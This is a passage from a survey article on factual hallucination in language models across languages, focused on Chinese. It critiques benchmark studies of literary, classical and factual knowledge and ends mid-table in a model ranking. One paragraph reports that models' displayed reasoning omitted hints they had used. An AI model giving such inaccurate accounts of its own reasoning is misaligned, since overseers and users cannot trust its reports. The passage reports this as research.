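The 0.026 doesn't measure only missing facts either. The probe will also fail if a model knows a fact from English text but doesn't recognise the name in Arabic, and translation errors in the claims would have the same effect. Judging a claim is also easier than producing an answer, because the claim already contains the name or date. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick out a multiple-choice answer they couldn't produce themselves. Failed recall may therefore cause a larger share of the gap when models have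 to write the answer.

### Where the answer gets lost

Researchers can also follow an answer through a model's layers with the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 2,619 facts, testing Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM 560M in seven.

When Llama 2 answered correctly in a language other than English, the English form of the answer usually emerged in the middle layers, and the word in the target language overtook it near the end. In many wrong answers, the correct English word also emerged in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was a different, incorrect word in the target language. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). BLOOM,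 whose training data is less dominated by English, had a mixture of mostly European languages in its middle layers.

To test whether the last layers caused the errors, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a simple formula fitted to correct answers in each language. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, which suggests that the original layers were losing some correct answers. But the researchers studied errors only on facts that the models got right in English, which excludes facts missing from a model altogether, so the study can't measure how common this kind of failure is.

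In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that Llama 3.2 3B made on a set of facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model got 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never became the leading candidate. About 17% of all answers therefore failed at the conversion step, and 62% failed earlier.

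Poor vocabulary alone doesn't explain the 17%. The model was right 56.1% of the time when the researchers gave it the English answer and asked for a translation. When they added a signal taken from translation tasks to the model's internal state, the share of correct English answers it successfully converted rose from 40% to 68%.

The larger group could include both missing facts and failed recall. The researchers took a second signal from prompts with five worked examples, averaged it over all languages and types of question, and added it at an early layer. Together, the two signals raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by almost 38 in the weakest language. The averaged signal doesn't contain the answer to any particular question, so the model must have stored many of the facts. However, the test required the answer to be the next word, so some of the gain may come from the model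 learning to reply in that form.

Von Rad and colleagues found that models failed to carry some correct English answers over into the target language, and that post-training reduced the problem. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that languages share much of a model's middle layers, yet models did better in English even when every language had an equal share of the training data. The amount of training text therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

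### When English is the worse language to ask in

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, found that translating questions from other languages into English often makes models less accurate. If models stored facts mainly in English, translation should help. They tested four models on 1,060 Chinese, 1,345 Korean and 1,466 Arabic multiple-choice questions that depend on factual knowledge, giving each question in the original language and in English translation. Each cell below gives the accuracy in the original language, then in English.

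| Model | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% / 54.5% | 63.6% / 60.3% | 61.6% / 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% / 59.1% | 65.5% / 62.8% | 71.4% / 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% / 52.8% | 69.6% / 62.1% | 79.9% / 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% / 61.2% | 78.1% / 67.6% | 83.8% / 77.5% |

All four models did better in the original Chinese and Korean. For Arabic, GPT-4o mini and Gemini also did better in the original, but Llama and Mistral did better in English. The best language to ask in therefore depends on both the model and the subject.

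Some of the advantage may come from bad translations. Google Translate produced the English versions and could have garbled local names or removed useful wording. But when Kang and Kim told Gemini to think in Chinese while answering English translations of the Chinese questions, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.4%. The translations were the same in both cases, so part of the lost accuracy probably came from Gemini failing to use knowledge learned in Chinese.

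This doesn't contradict Chataigner and colleagues, who got more accurate biographies in low-resource languages by asking in English. Those biographies were mostly of people whom English texts cover well, while a model's training data may contain more about Korean history in Korean than in English.

The language of the question also affects which documents a model relies on. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked each question in both languages and chose facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

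When only the non-English article contained the answer, the five larger commercial models did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the article's language. The three small open models did 12 to 18 points better in the article's language. The researchers then put a conflicting answer into the English article. Across all eight models, agreement with the non-English article averaged 55.7 points higher when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. After the researchers swapped the two answers, the gap reversed and was 45 to 65 points.

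The models therefore tended to follow whichever article matched the language of the question, even when the other one was right, rather than simply preferring English. The experiment used supplied documents, so it doesn't explain errors from memory, but it means that a mistake in one language's sources could mislead mainly the people who ask in that language.

### Predictions for tuning

A model that lacks facts needs new text that contains them. Continued pretraining on Chinese could reduce errors about Chinese subjects, but mainly those that the new text covers. The once-seen bound suggests that the text should also repeat each fact, for instance in several articles. Adding many facts that appear only once would barely reduce the share that a calibrated model has to guess.

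If the model has stored the facts but can't retrieve them in Chinese, it needs better alignment between languages, so that a Chinese question draws on the same stored knowledge as an English one. Developers might train it on matching questions in both languages or reward it for giving the same answer in each. This should improve answers even about facts that are absent from the tuning data, but it can't help with a fact that the model has never been trained on in any language. Alignment towards English alone could also make answers worse on subjects where the model's Chinese knowledge is better.

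A training experiment could separate these effects by including some facts in the Chinese tuning text and leaving out others that the model already knows in English. If accuracy in Chinese rises only for the included facts, the tuning has mostly added knowledge. If it rises equally for both groups of facts, the tuning has mostly improved recall.

Training a model to abstain on questions where its repeated answers disagree could also reduce scattered errors. This wouldn't catch systematic errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is as consistent as one that is always right.

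## Literary tasks: reading and quoting books in Chinese

A question about a novel's plot may depend on details hundreds of pages apart. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about whole books, the Chinese novels average more than 320,000 tokens. Most of the 12 models tested struggled with texts of that length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

Understanding literature also takes knowledge that isn't in the text. One modern Chinese poem mentions "autumn waters", which readers of the philosopher Zhuangzi would recognise as an allusion to his work. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic*, found that GPT-5.1 missed the allusion and misread the poem's theme.

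A quotation must match the source exactly, so a model that changes three characters in a line of Tang poetry has misquoted it, even if the meaning is the same. When interpreting a novel, though, a reader may reasonably claim that someone in the story acts out of guilt even if the book never mentions guilt. A grader who accepts only what the text states would count that claim as a hallucination.

### The whole-book reading study

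The claim that tuning for Chinese reduces hallucination comes partly from *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model* (Liu, Lu and Wei, 2025). Despite its title, the paper reports an experiment on six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The researchers took 50 multiple-choice questions from a set of 500, choosing four or five at each level of difficulty. The questions cover 14 books that Chinese pupils read in junior secondary school, including *Journey to the West*, *300 Tang Poems* and a translation of *Jane Eyre*. Topics include plot details, characters, themes and rhetorical devices. The models apparently answered from memory, since the paper doesn't mention giving them the books.

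The prompt told each model to set out its reasoning in detail. The researchers then read all 300 responses line by line and sorted the errors into four types:

- Misreading, such as confusing places, events or the relationships between characters.
- Fabrication, such as inventing a plot event or a quotation.
- Logical flaws, such as a missing step or an unjustified claim about cause and effect.
- Formal errors, such as irregular wording or formatting.

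The study's hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one error in the reasoning, even if the final answer is right. Its hallucination index is the average number of errors per response. The index counts all errors equally, so a misplaced event counts as much as an invented chapter, although Liu and colleagues describe the index as a measure of severity. Both measures also include formal errors, which need not involve a false statement.

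| Model | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, faulty reasoning | Wrong answer | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 5 | 8 | 84% | 26% |
| Kimi 1.5 | 33 | 3 | 14 | 72% | 34% |
| ERNIE Bot X1 | 29 | 6 | 15 | 70% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 11 | 15 | 70% | 52% |
| Grok 3 | 23 | 7 | 20 | 60% | 54% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 14 | 22 | 14 | 72% | 70% |

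The first three models are Chinese and the other three are American. The Chinese models averaged 75.3% accuracy and a 34% hallucination rate, compared with 67.3% and 58.7% for the American ones. All of the 86 wrong answers except one of o1's came with faulty reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest hallucination index, at 0.36, and o1 the highest, at 1.24. In other words, the researchers marked 18 errors in R1's 50 responses and 62 in o1's.

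Liu and colleagues marked 205 errors across all six models, including 86 misreadings and 82 fabrications. In about two-thirds of the fabrications, the model invented plot or characters to fill a gap in its knowledge. The rest included irrelevant material and fake quotations. Misreading and fabrication occurred together 33 times, and Liu and colleagues conclude that one leads to the other. That is plausible, but finding both errors in the same response doesn't show which caused which.

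Questions that required logical reasoning produced the most errors, 34 in 30 responses, while those labelled "creative interpretation" produced eight in 30. The researchers suggest that open-ended tasks depend less on precise facts. But these questions were multiple-choice with one accepted answer, so the result is weak evidence of how models behave when they are free to interpret.

The index was 0.78 for fiction, 0.63 for prose and 0.43 for poetry. The difference between genres was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and the low poetry figure comes mostly from one book. There were five errors in 24 responses about *300 Tang Poems*, compared with 13 in 18 about Ai Qing's modern poems, an index of 0.72, close to that for fiction. Tang poems are short and widely reproduced online, which probably makes them easier to recall.

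### Other explanations for the Chinese models' lead

Liu and colleagues attribute the Chinese models' lower hallucination rate to deeper optimisation for Chinese, and conclude that "language- and culture-specific tuning plays a critical role". Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared six finished products from six companies rather than one model before and after tuning.

The gap between the Chinese and American models is also less reliable than it appears from the averages. The Chinese models made errors in 51 of 150 responses and the American models in 88 of 150, a difference of 37. Wrong answers account for only 11 of that difference. The other 26 come from right answers with faulty reasoning, which the Chinese models gave 14 times and the American models 40 times, including 22 from o1 alone.

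Excluding o1 lowers the American rate from 59% to 53%, and excluding DeepSeek-R1, the best Chinese model, raises the Chinese rate from 34% to 38%. With both excluded, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. All the significant differences the paper reports between pairs of models involve o1.

Six models are also very few for a claim about Chinese and foreign models in general. If hallucination rates had nothing to do with where a model came from, the three Chinese models would still have the three lowest rates one time in 20. The difference in accuracy is even weaker evidence, since it amounts to 12 right answers out of 150, and a simple test that treats the responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13.

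#### What the coders could see

The result for o1 depends on the reasoning displayed to users, which is a summary written by a model, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) confirms that ChatGPT displays these summaries. By contrast, Anthropic chose to show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning.

The paper doesn't specify whether the coders graded o1's summary or the explanation that the prompt asked each model to write. If they used the summary, they graded o1 on a different kind of text from Claude. A summary could leave out errors, making o1 look better than it was, or skip steps or add mistakes of its own, making o1 look worse. Using the explanations would make the comparison fairer. The 300 responses total about 250,000 characters, or roughly 830 each, so the coders may well have read fairly short explanations for every model.

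Even raw reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. When Anthropic put hints in questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the models' reasoning did not always mention the hints they had used. A right answer with faulty reasoning may therefore mean that the model guessed, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or that it recalled the answer and explained it badly. The explanation would mislead a pupil in both cases, but the answer itself would be unreliable only if the model had guessed.

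#### DeepSeek-R1 as a checker

The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1, the best performer, to check the human coding of all 300 responses, including its own. R1's assessment matched the human coding for 198. The researchers reviewed the coding of the other 102 again, keeping it in 81 cases, adding R1's suggestions in 12 and revising it in nine.

This is a conflict of interest, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 changes had favoured the Chinese models, the difference would still have been at least 16 responses. A second person had also coded 60 responses independently, and the agreement was fairly good (kappa = 0.76). The paper doesn't report whether the main coders knew which model had written each response, which is a more serious concern.

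Liu and colleagues propose reducing hallucination by having a more reliable model correct a less reliable one, or by having models abstain when they are uncertain. They didn't test either method on their own questions. They cite experiments on other material, including one in which correction by another model cut Baichuan-13B's hallucination rate on medical data by 51.4%. They also cite R1's checking as evidence that correction works, although they overruled R1 in four-fifths of the disagreements.

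#### Chinese books and translated books

If cultural tuning explained the Chinese models' lead, the lead should be larger on *The Scholars*, a satire of the imperial examinations, than on *Jane Eyre*. The paper gives the index for each book only across all six models, not for each group of models. Its confidence intervals show how many responses each figure is based on. The table below combines these figures.

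| Books | Responses | Errors | Errors per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 114 | 89 | 0.78 |
| Translated novels | 60 | 47 | 0.78 |
| All Chinese books | 198 | 138 | 0.70 |
| All translated books | 102 | 67 | 0.66 |

Liu and colleagues argue that novels are difficult partly because of implied cultural knowledge, and they show that models confused the titles of imperial examination candidates. But the models made errors at about the same rate on Chinese and translated novels. The Chinese novel *The Scholars* and the Soviet novel *How the Steel Was Tempered* tied for the highest index, at 1.04.

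These totals could still hide a cultural effect. The Chinese models may have done better on the Chinese books and the American models on the translated ones, with the two differences cancelling out.

An English version of the questions would also have helped show whether o1's high error rate on *Jane Eyre* had much to do with Chinese. If the rate were much lower in English, the language would be a likely cause, though that still wouldn't show whether tuning could fix it.

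Another possibility is that the Chinese models were trained on more of the relevant material. The questions follow the national curriculum, and Chinese websites probably contain many summaries of the same books and practice questions about them. Training on more of these pages would help a model even without special tuning for Chinese literature.

### Tracing quotations in classical Chinese

There is stronger evidence that some Chinese models know more about Chinese literature. *Fùxì* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 21 tasks in classical Chinese, the written language of China for over two thousand years. In several tasks, the model must name the poem that contains a given line, the source of a famous quotation, or the book or essay an idiom comes from. In another, it reads a modern Chinese translation of a classical poem and must produce the original.

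These questions have no answer options, so a model can't answer by elimination and may invent a source if it doesn't know the real one. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Source of a poem line | Source of a quotation | Source of an idiom | Original of a translated poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 58% | 75% | 41% | 73% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 52% | 82% | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46% | 61% | 43% | 78% |
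| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 45% | 19% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 13% | 36% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8% | 29% | 4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 17% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are the only American models in the table. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, did about as well as GPT-4o, and the large Chinese models did far better. Accuracy also rose with size within the Qwen 2.5 family. On poem lines, it went from 11% with 1.5 billion parameters to 46% with 72 billion. The best explanation for the Chinese models' lead is probably that their developers trained them on more classical text, but GLM-4 9B's low scores suggest that Chinese models don't always do well.

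The last column reports a test of recall across two forms of Chinese. Models have to recognise a classical Chinese poem from a modern paraphrase, much as the ECLeKTic questions require them to recognise a fact in another language. GPT-4o failed on nearly two-thirds of the poems. It may not have known them or may have been unable to connect the two versions, and the test doesn't check whether it could recite a poem when given the title.

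Like the ECLeKTic scores, these figures from Zhao and colleagues aren't hallucination rates. The 54% of GPT-4o's answers about quotations that were incorrect could be mostly inventions or mostly abstentions. The researchers report from an error analysis that smaller models hallucinated more, but they don't give the number of invented sources for each model.

The grader was a version of Qwen2 7B trained on answers that people had marked. It agreed with human experts on 90% of 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, and did particularly well on the sources of poem lines (kappa 0.905). The researchers checked it only on GPT-4o's answers, so its accuracy on the Qwen models' answers is unknown.

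#### Models before and after extra Chinese training

*Fùxì* also includes two models that developers had adapted for Chinese, along with the original versions. Comparing each adapted model with its original comes closer to testing the effect of tuning than any comparison of models from different companies.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese version | Qwen2 7B | Xunzi version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
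| Classical reading comprehension | 30.0% | 37.0% | 77.0% | 45.0% |
| Source of a poem line | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| Source of a quotation | 3.0% | 2.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Source of an idiom | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 23.9% |
| Dynasty of a book | 9.1% | 2.7% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

The Chinese version of Llama, which has a larger Chinese vocabulary and extra pretraining, improved on multiple-choice reading comprehension but did not improve at tracing sources. These results don't support Zhao and colleagues' description of it as better on all the tasks. Xunzi, which specialises in classical texts, became much better at tracing idioms but worse at poem lines and reading comprehension. The researchers think it lost some of its ability to follow instructions, so part of the drop may come from badly formed answers rather than lost knowledge.

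*AncientBench* (2025), another test of ancient Chinese, reports a third example, in which Yi 1.5 9B was fine-tuned on questions and answers about the language. The model's score on the forms of characters rose from 42.7 to 50.8, but its score on understanding text in context fell from 56.9 to 50.9. The average rose by only 1.5 points.

In all three cases, extra Chinese training improved some skills and damaged others. A developer who wants a model to quote the classics reliably would need to test quotation directly, because better reading scores don't guarantee accurate quotations.

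### Poems that the models had not seen

Models' success with famous books may depend mostly on memory. To reduce that advantage, Lan and colleagues built Peony from 800 modern poems by six living poets. The collection came out in November 2025, after the reported training cutoff of every model they tested.

Peony has four multiple-choice tasks: ordering shuffled stanzas, ordering shuffled lines, choosing a missing image and choosing a missing sentence. The table gives the average accuracy across all four, with and without the model's reasoning mode.

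| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.0% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.3% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 47.0% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat every Chinese model by almost ten points overall. Its lead was largest on choosing missing sentences, where it scored 64% and no other model reached 50%. It scored slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on choosing images. GPT-5.1, the other American model, came last among the models tested without reasoning.

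These results suggest that Chinese models aren't better at literary Chinese in general. They are still consistent with the Chinese models' advantage in *Fùxì*, because Peony tests how well a model follows an unfamiliar poem rather than how much literature it has memorised. The two American models finished first and last in their groups, so the choice of American models can determine the result. The same could be true of the whole-book study, which included only three American models.

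Even Gemini 3 Pro rarely got a whole poem right. It filled in every missing sentence correctly in only 31% of the poems.

Lan and colleagues tried to remove the need for interpretation from their questions. Two professional poets reviewed the questions, discarded those about images that had more than one plausible answer, and rewrote most of the wrong options that DeepSeek V4 Pro had suggested. A unique answer makes scoring simple, but a wrong choice is not a hallucination, because a model that picks "moonlight" where the poet wrote "red leaves" has made a different literary choice without asserting anything false.

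### Separating invention from interpretation

When models write freely about a book, graders have to decide which unsupported statements are acceptable. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the ending of *Inception* as an example. The main character spins a top that will fall if he is awake, and the film ends before showing whether it does. A summary that says the top is about to fall goes beyond what the film shows, but many viewers would accept it.

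Subbiah and colleagues give each claim one of four labels: supported, unsupported, ambiguous or commentary. Commentary covers general remarks, such as that a story is about love overcoming obstacles. The treatment of ambiguous claims can change the hallucination rate. Suppose a summary has 100 claims, of which 80 are supported, five contradict the book and 15 are ambiguous. The rate is 5% if graders accept the ambiguous claims and 20% if they reject them. If Chinese graders were stricter than English ones, the same summary could have a hallucination rate four times as high in Chinese.

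The researchers measured how often readers disagree, using summaries of 32 English short stories by amateur writers. All three readers gave the same verdict on 73% of claims written by models and 76% of claims written by people, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement is therefore normal when people judge summaries of fiction and doesn't by itself mean that a model hallucinated.

The ambiguity came mostly from a slightly different word, an assumed detail or an omitted cause in the summary, rather than from deliberate interpretation. Such claims can often be repaired. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite doubtful claims to match the story more closely, full agreement between the three readers rose from 36% to 57%, and the share of claims that most readers considered faithful rose from 20% to 89%. For *Inception*, a rewrite could say that the top wobbles and the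 film ends before it falls.

*FABLES* (2024) collected 3,158 human judgements of claims in summaries of whole books. In a sample of 205 unfaithful claims, only 7% were subjective, 32% concerned events, and 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship. Rules for scoring interpretations may therefore matter less for plot summaries than for essays about a book's meaning. Both studies used English summaries, however, and Chinese readers might distinguish interpretations from errors differently.

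For Chinese, *LongNovel* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by starting from human-written summaries, which serve as a reference for detecting errors. One annotator summarized each section of 29 Chinese books, and two others corrected the summary. The English half of the test uses different books, so comparing the two halves can't isolate the effect of language.

The coders in the whole-book study used one label when a model filled a gap in its knowledge with a guess, often marked by "possibly" or "perhaps", and another when it confidently stated a plot event that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 often confused the two when it checked the coding. Both counted towards the hallucination rate, but many of the hedged guesses would not count under Kim and colleagues' definition, which excludes expressed uncertainty.

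#### Poets and models as judges

In *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) had six poets grade GPT-4's interpretations of 48 of the poets' own recent poems. The poets scored how well each interpretation matched what they had meant, from 0 to 100 on eight aspects, including content, imagery, rhythm and emotion.

For the 40 poems in common modern styles, the average across the eight aspects was about 79. GPT-4 did worse when asked to pick the most poetic sentence in each of the 48 poems. It chose the same sentence as the poet 20 times, another poetic sentence 25 times, and a sentence with no poetic quality three times.

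The author's intention provides a fixed standard, but readers often find meanings in a poem that its author didn't plan. A score of 79 therefore doesn't mean that 21% of the interpretation was false. The method also can't be used for most of the school classics, because their authors are dead.

Wang and colleagues then asked four models to grade the same interpretations. For the 40 common poems, the models' averages ranged from 91 to 94, at least 11 points above the poets'. Scores from the two Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Qwen 2.5 Max, were as high as those from GPT-4o and o1-preview, so being built for Chinese evidently didn't make a model grade Chinese poetry more strictly.

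Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, found a similar bias when models judged poems written by models. The model judges gave high scores to imitations of Tang poetry that broke its strict rules on sound patterns, while human experts were much more critical. An automated literary test could therefore underestimate errors in Chinese even if it used a Chinese model as the judge.

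Scores based on matching words are no better for interpretation. *Fùxì* grades explanations of idioms and poems with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference. A correct explanation that is worded differently would score close to zero, as would an invented one. On idioms, InternLM 2.5 7B scored 85.5, while GPT-4o scored 3.0 and Qwen-Max 1.9. A small model is unlikely to have understood idioms so much better than two large ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that InternLM's training data included more of the relevant texts, which would help it reproduce the expected wording.

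Quotations are easier to check because graders can compare them with the book. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can find passages that support claims by literary scholars. The same approach would suit Chinese literature. A grader could accept several readings of a Tang poem and still reject any that relies on a line the poet never wrote. The test draws mainly on Western books, and its researchers warn that the results may not apply to other traditions.

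## Models built for one language compared with general models on factual questions

Chinese models generally do better on ordinary factual questions about China. This is consistent with the explanation that they are better at tracing classical quotations because their developers trained them on more Chinese text. On other subjects, the best American models have usually matched or beaten them, even when the questions are in Chinese. Results for models built for Arabic, Persian, Korean and Indian languages are also mixed.

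### Early Chinese tests

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, a set of 450 questions designed to make models fail. 206 of them test knowledge, such as what triggered the Battle of Yiling (the death of the general Guan Yu). The other 244 are misleading, such as one that asks what kind of tree grows on the moon, where Chinese legend places an osmanthus.

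GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 93% of the time. Of the 24 models tested, 22 were Chinese and two came from OpenAI. Eighteen gave non-hallucinated answers less than half the time. The table shows the share of non-hallucinated answers for some of the models, with a separate column for results on the 69 hardest misleading questions.

| Model | Misleading | Misleading, hard | Knowledge | All |
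|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot (with search) | 71% | 46% | 76% | 69% |
| Baichuan2 53B (with search) | 59% | 43% | 84% | 68% |
| abab5.5 | 61% | 39% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 58% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 23% | 31% | 47% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 62% | 25% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 30% | 19% | 39% |

The four best models overall were Chinese assistants that could apparently search the web, so their lead is weak evidence of what they had learned in training. Among the models without search, GPT-4 came second to abab5.5, a Chinese model. GPT-4 did better than any other model on both kinds of misleading question, but on knowledge questions it only matched Baichuan2 13B.

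The choice of questions also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The researchers kept a knowledge question only if ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the Chinese model Puyu each got it wrong at least three times out of five. GPT-3.5 was therefore bound to score badly, and GPT-4 may have lacked some of the same knowledge.

The chat version of Baichuan2 13B did much better than the base version on HalluQA's misleading questions (62% against 23%) but worse on its knowledge questions (32% against 46%). Cheng and colleagues suggest that post-training damaged the model's knowledge. The chat version may also have declined to answer more often, which HalluQA counts as a hallucination unless the question has no answer.

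*UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023) used news articles instead of questions. Five Chinese models continued articles from Chinese news sites, and the researchers selected fluent continuations that shared few keywords with the real article. GPT-4 labeled the keywords that looked false and people checked its labels, which left 5,141 continuations with confirmed hallucinations.

Eight Chinese models and three from OpenAI were then tested on classifying individual keywords as hallucinated or not. Two versions of GPT-4 classified about 70% of keywords correctly. Every other model scored between 50% and 54%, hardly better than guessing.

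The ranking changed when the models wrote continuations themselves. About 34% of the keywords from the Chinese models Aquila 34B and Xinyu2 70B also appeared in the real article, compared with 28% and 31% for the two versions of GPT-4. This measure is crude because a true detail that the journalist left out counts against the model. Still, the results suggest that a model can be good at spotting false statements without being better at avoiding them.

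Xinyu2 70B appears to be a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on Chinese news. It scored 58% at choosing the accurate one of two continuations, second to the newer GPT-4 at 60%. Liang and colleagues didn't test Llama 2 itself, so the effect of the extra training is unknown.

### Chinese SimpleQA and C-FAITH

*Chinese SimpleQA* is more informative because it reports wrong answers and abstentions separately. A language model wrote 10,000 questions from Wikipedia and other sources. Researchers at Alibaba discarded the questions that four strong models all answered correctly, and two people checked each remaining question against published sources. The final 3,000 questions cover six topics, with only 323 about Chinese culture.

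The last two columns below are F-scores, which combine accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong over attempted | F-score, Chinese culture | F-score, natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 63.8% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 27.3% | 45.7 | 72.3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.9% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 30.9% | 61.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 1.4% | 39.3% | 39.9% | 39.4 | 62.0 |
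| GLM-4-Plus | 58.7% | 7.4% | 33.9% | 36.6% | 56.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.4% | 7.1% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 36.3 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 28.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.3% | 9.4% | 52.3% | 57.7% | 22.9 | 40.4 |

OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first of 41 models, slightly ahead of Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Doubao led by 16 points on Chinese culture, but o1-preview scored higher on each of the other five topics. GLM-4-Plus, another Chinese model, and GPT-4o were almost equal overall, but GLM-4-Plus led by 17 points on Chinese culture. Among these top models, the Chinese models' advantage seems to come from knowing more about China rather than from being more reliable in Chinese.

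Among models of similar size, however, Qwen 2.5 72B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 13 points on Chinese culture and 16 on natural science. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama by about 11 to 12 points on both topics. Cultural knowledge can't explain the lead in science. Qwen may be better at using scientific knowledge in Chinese, or it may know more science, and a test given only in Chinese can't distinguish the two.

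The models' ranking also depends on how readily they abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 26.4% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 33.9% for GLM-4-Plus, but it abstained almost four times as often. When the two models did answer, they were wrong equally often.

Letting the models search for information reduced the differences between them. The gap in F-score between GPT-4o and the small Qwen 2.5 3B shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3.

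In *C-FAITH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test almost entirely automatically. They used Qwen2 72B to write questions, correct answers and false answers from 1,399 articles in Chinese online encyclopedias, and to filter out faulty items. Human annotators accepted 98.7% of a sample of 300 correct answers that had passed the filter. The test has 60,702 items, which are open questions, multiple-choice questions or true-or-false statements.

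Averaged over the three formats, GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate of 16 models, at 16.5%, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 17.5%. On open questions, which are closest to ordinary use, the order was reversed:

| Model | Hallucination rate on open questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.6% |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% |
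| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% |

The difference between the top two models is too small to mean much, especially since GPT-4o also graded the open answers. Which of the two hallucinated more also depended on the type of question. GPT-4o's rate was higher on questions about names (32% against 27%) and lower on those about times and places (36% against 39%).

On C-FAITH, Doubao hallucinated more than GPT-4o, although it gave far fewer wrong answers on Chinese SimpleQA. The difference in subjects may be one reason, since C-FAITH includes many questions about celebrities and entertainment. How abstentions were scored may also matter. Zhang and colleagues counted an open answer as hallucinated if it conflicted with the correct one, which should exclude "I don't know". But they didn't report abstentions separately, and if the judge counted some of them as conflicts, this would have raised Doubao's hallucination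 rate more than GPT-4o's.

The paper also gives two conflicting hallucination rates on open questions for GPT-3.5, 45.69% and 54.31%. They add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the accuracy. The same is true of Qwen 2.5 14B. The rates in the table above don't have this problem.

### The University of Hong Kong ranking

In a later evaluation, *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and found the leading American models clearly ahead. They measured factuality with questions that require looking up information, questions with contradictory premises, and false facts to identify. They measured faithfulness by checking whether answers followed the instructions and agreed with the supplied text.

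HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives the results as scores, where a higher score means better control of hallucination. The final score is the average of the other two, apart from rounding.

| Rank | Model | Factuality | Faithfulness | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| 2 | GPT-5 (Auto) | 68 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 | 83 |
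| 4 | Claude 4 Opus | 64 | 96 | 80 |
| 5 | Grok 4 | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| 6 | o3 | 49 | 100 | 75 |
| 7 | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| 8 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 60 | 84 | 72 |
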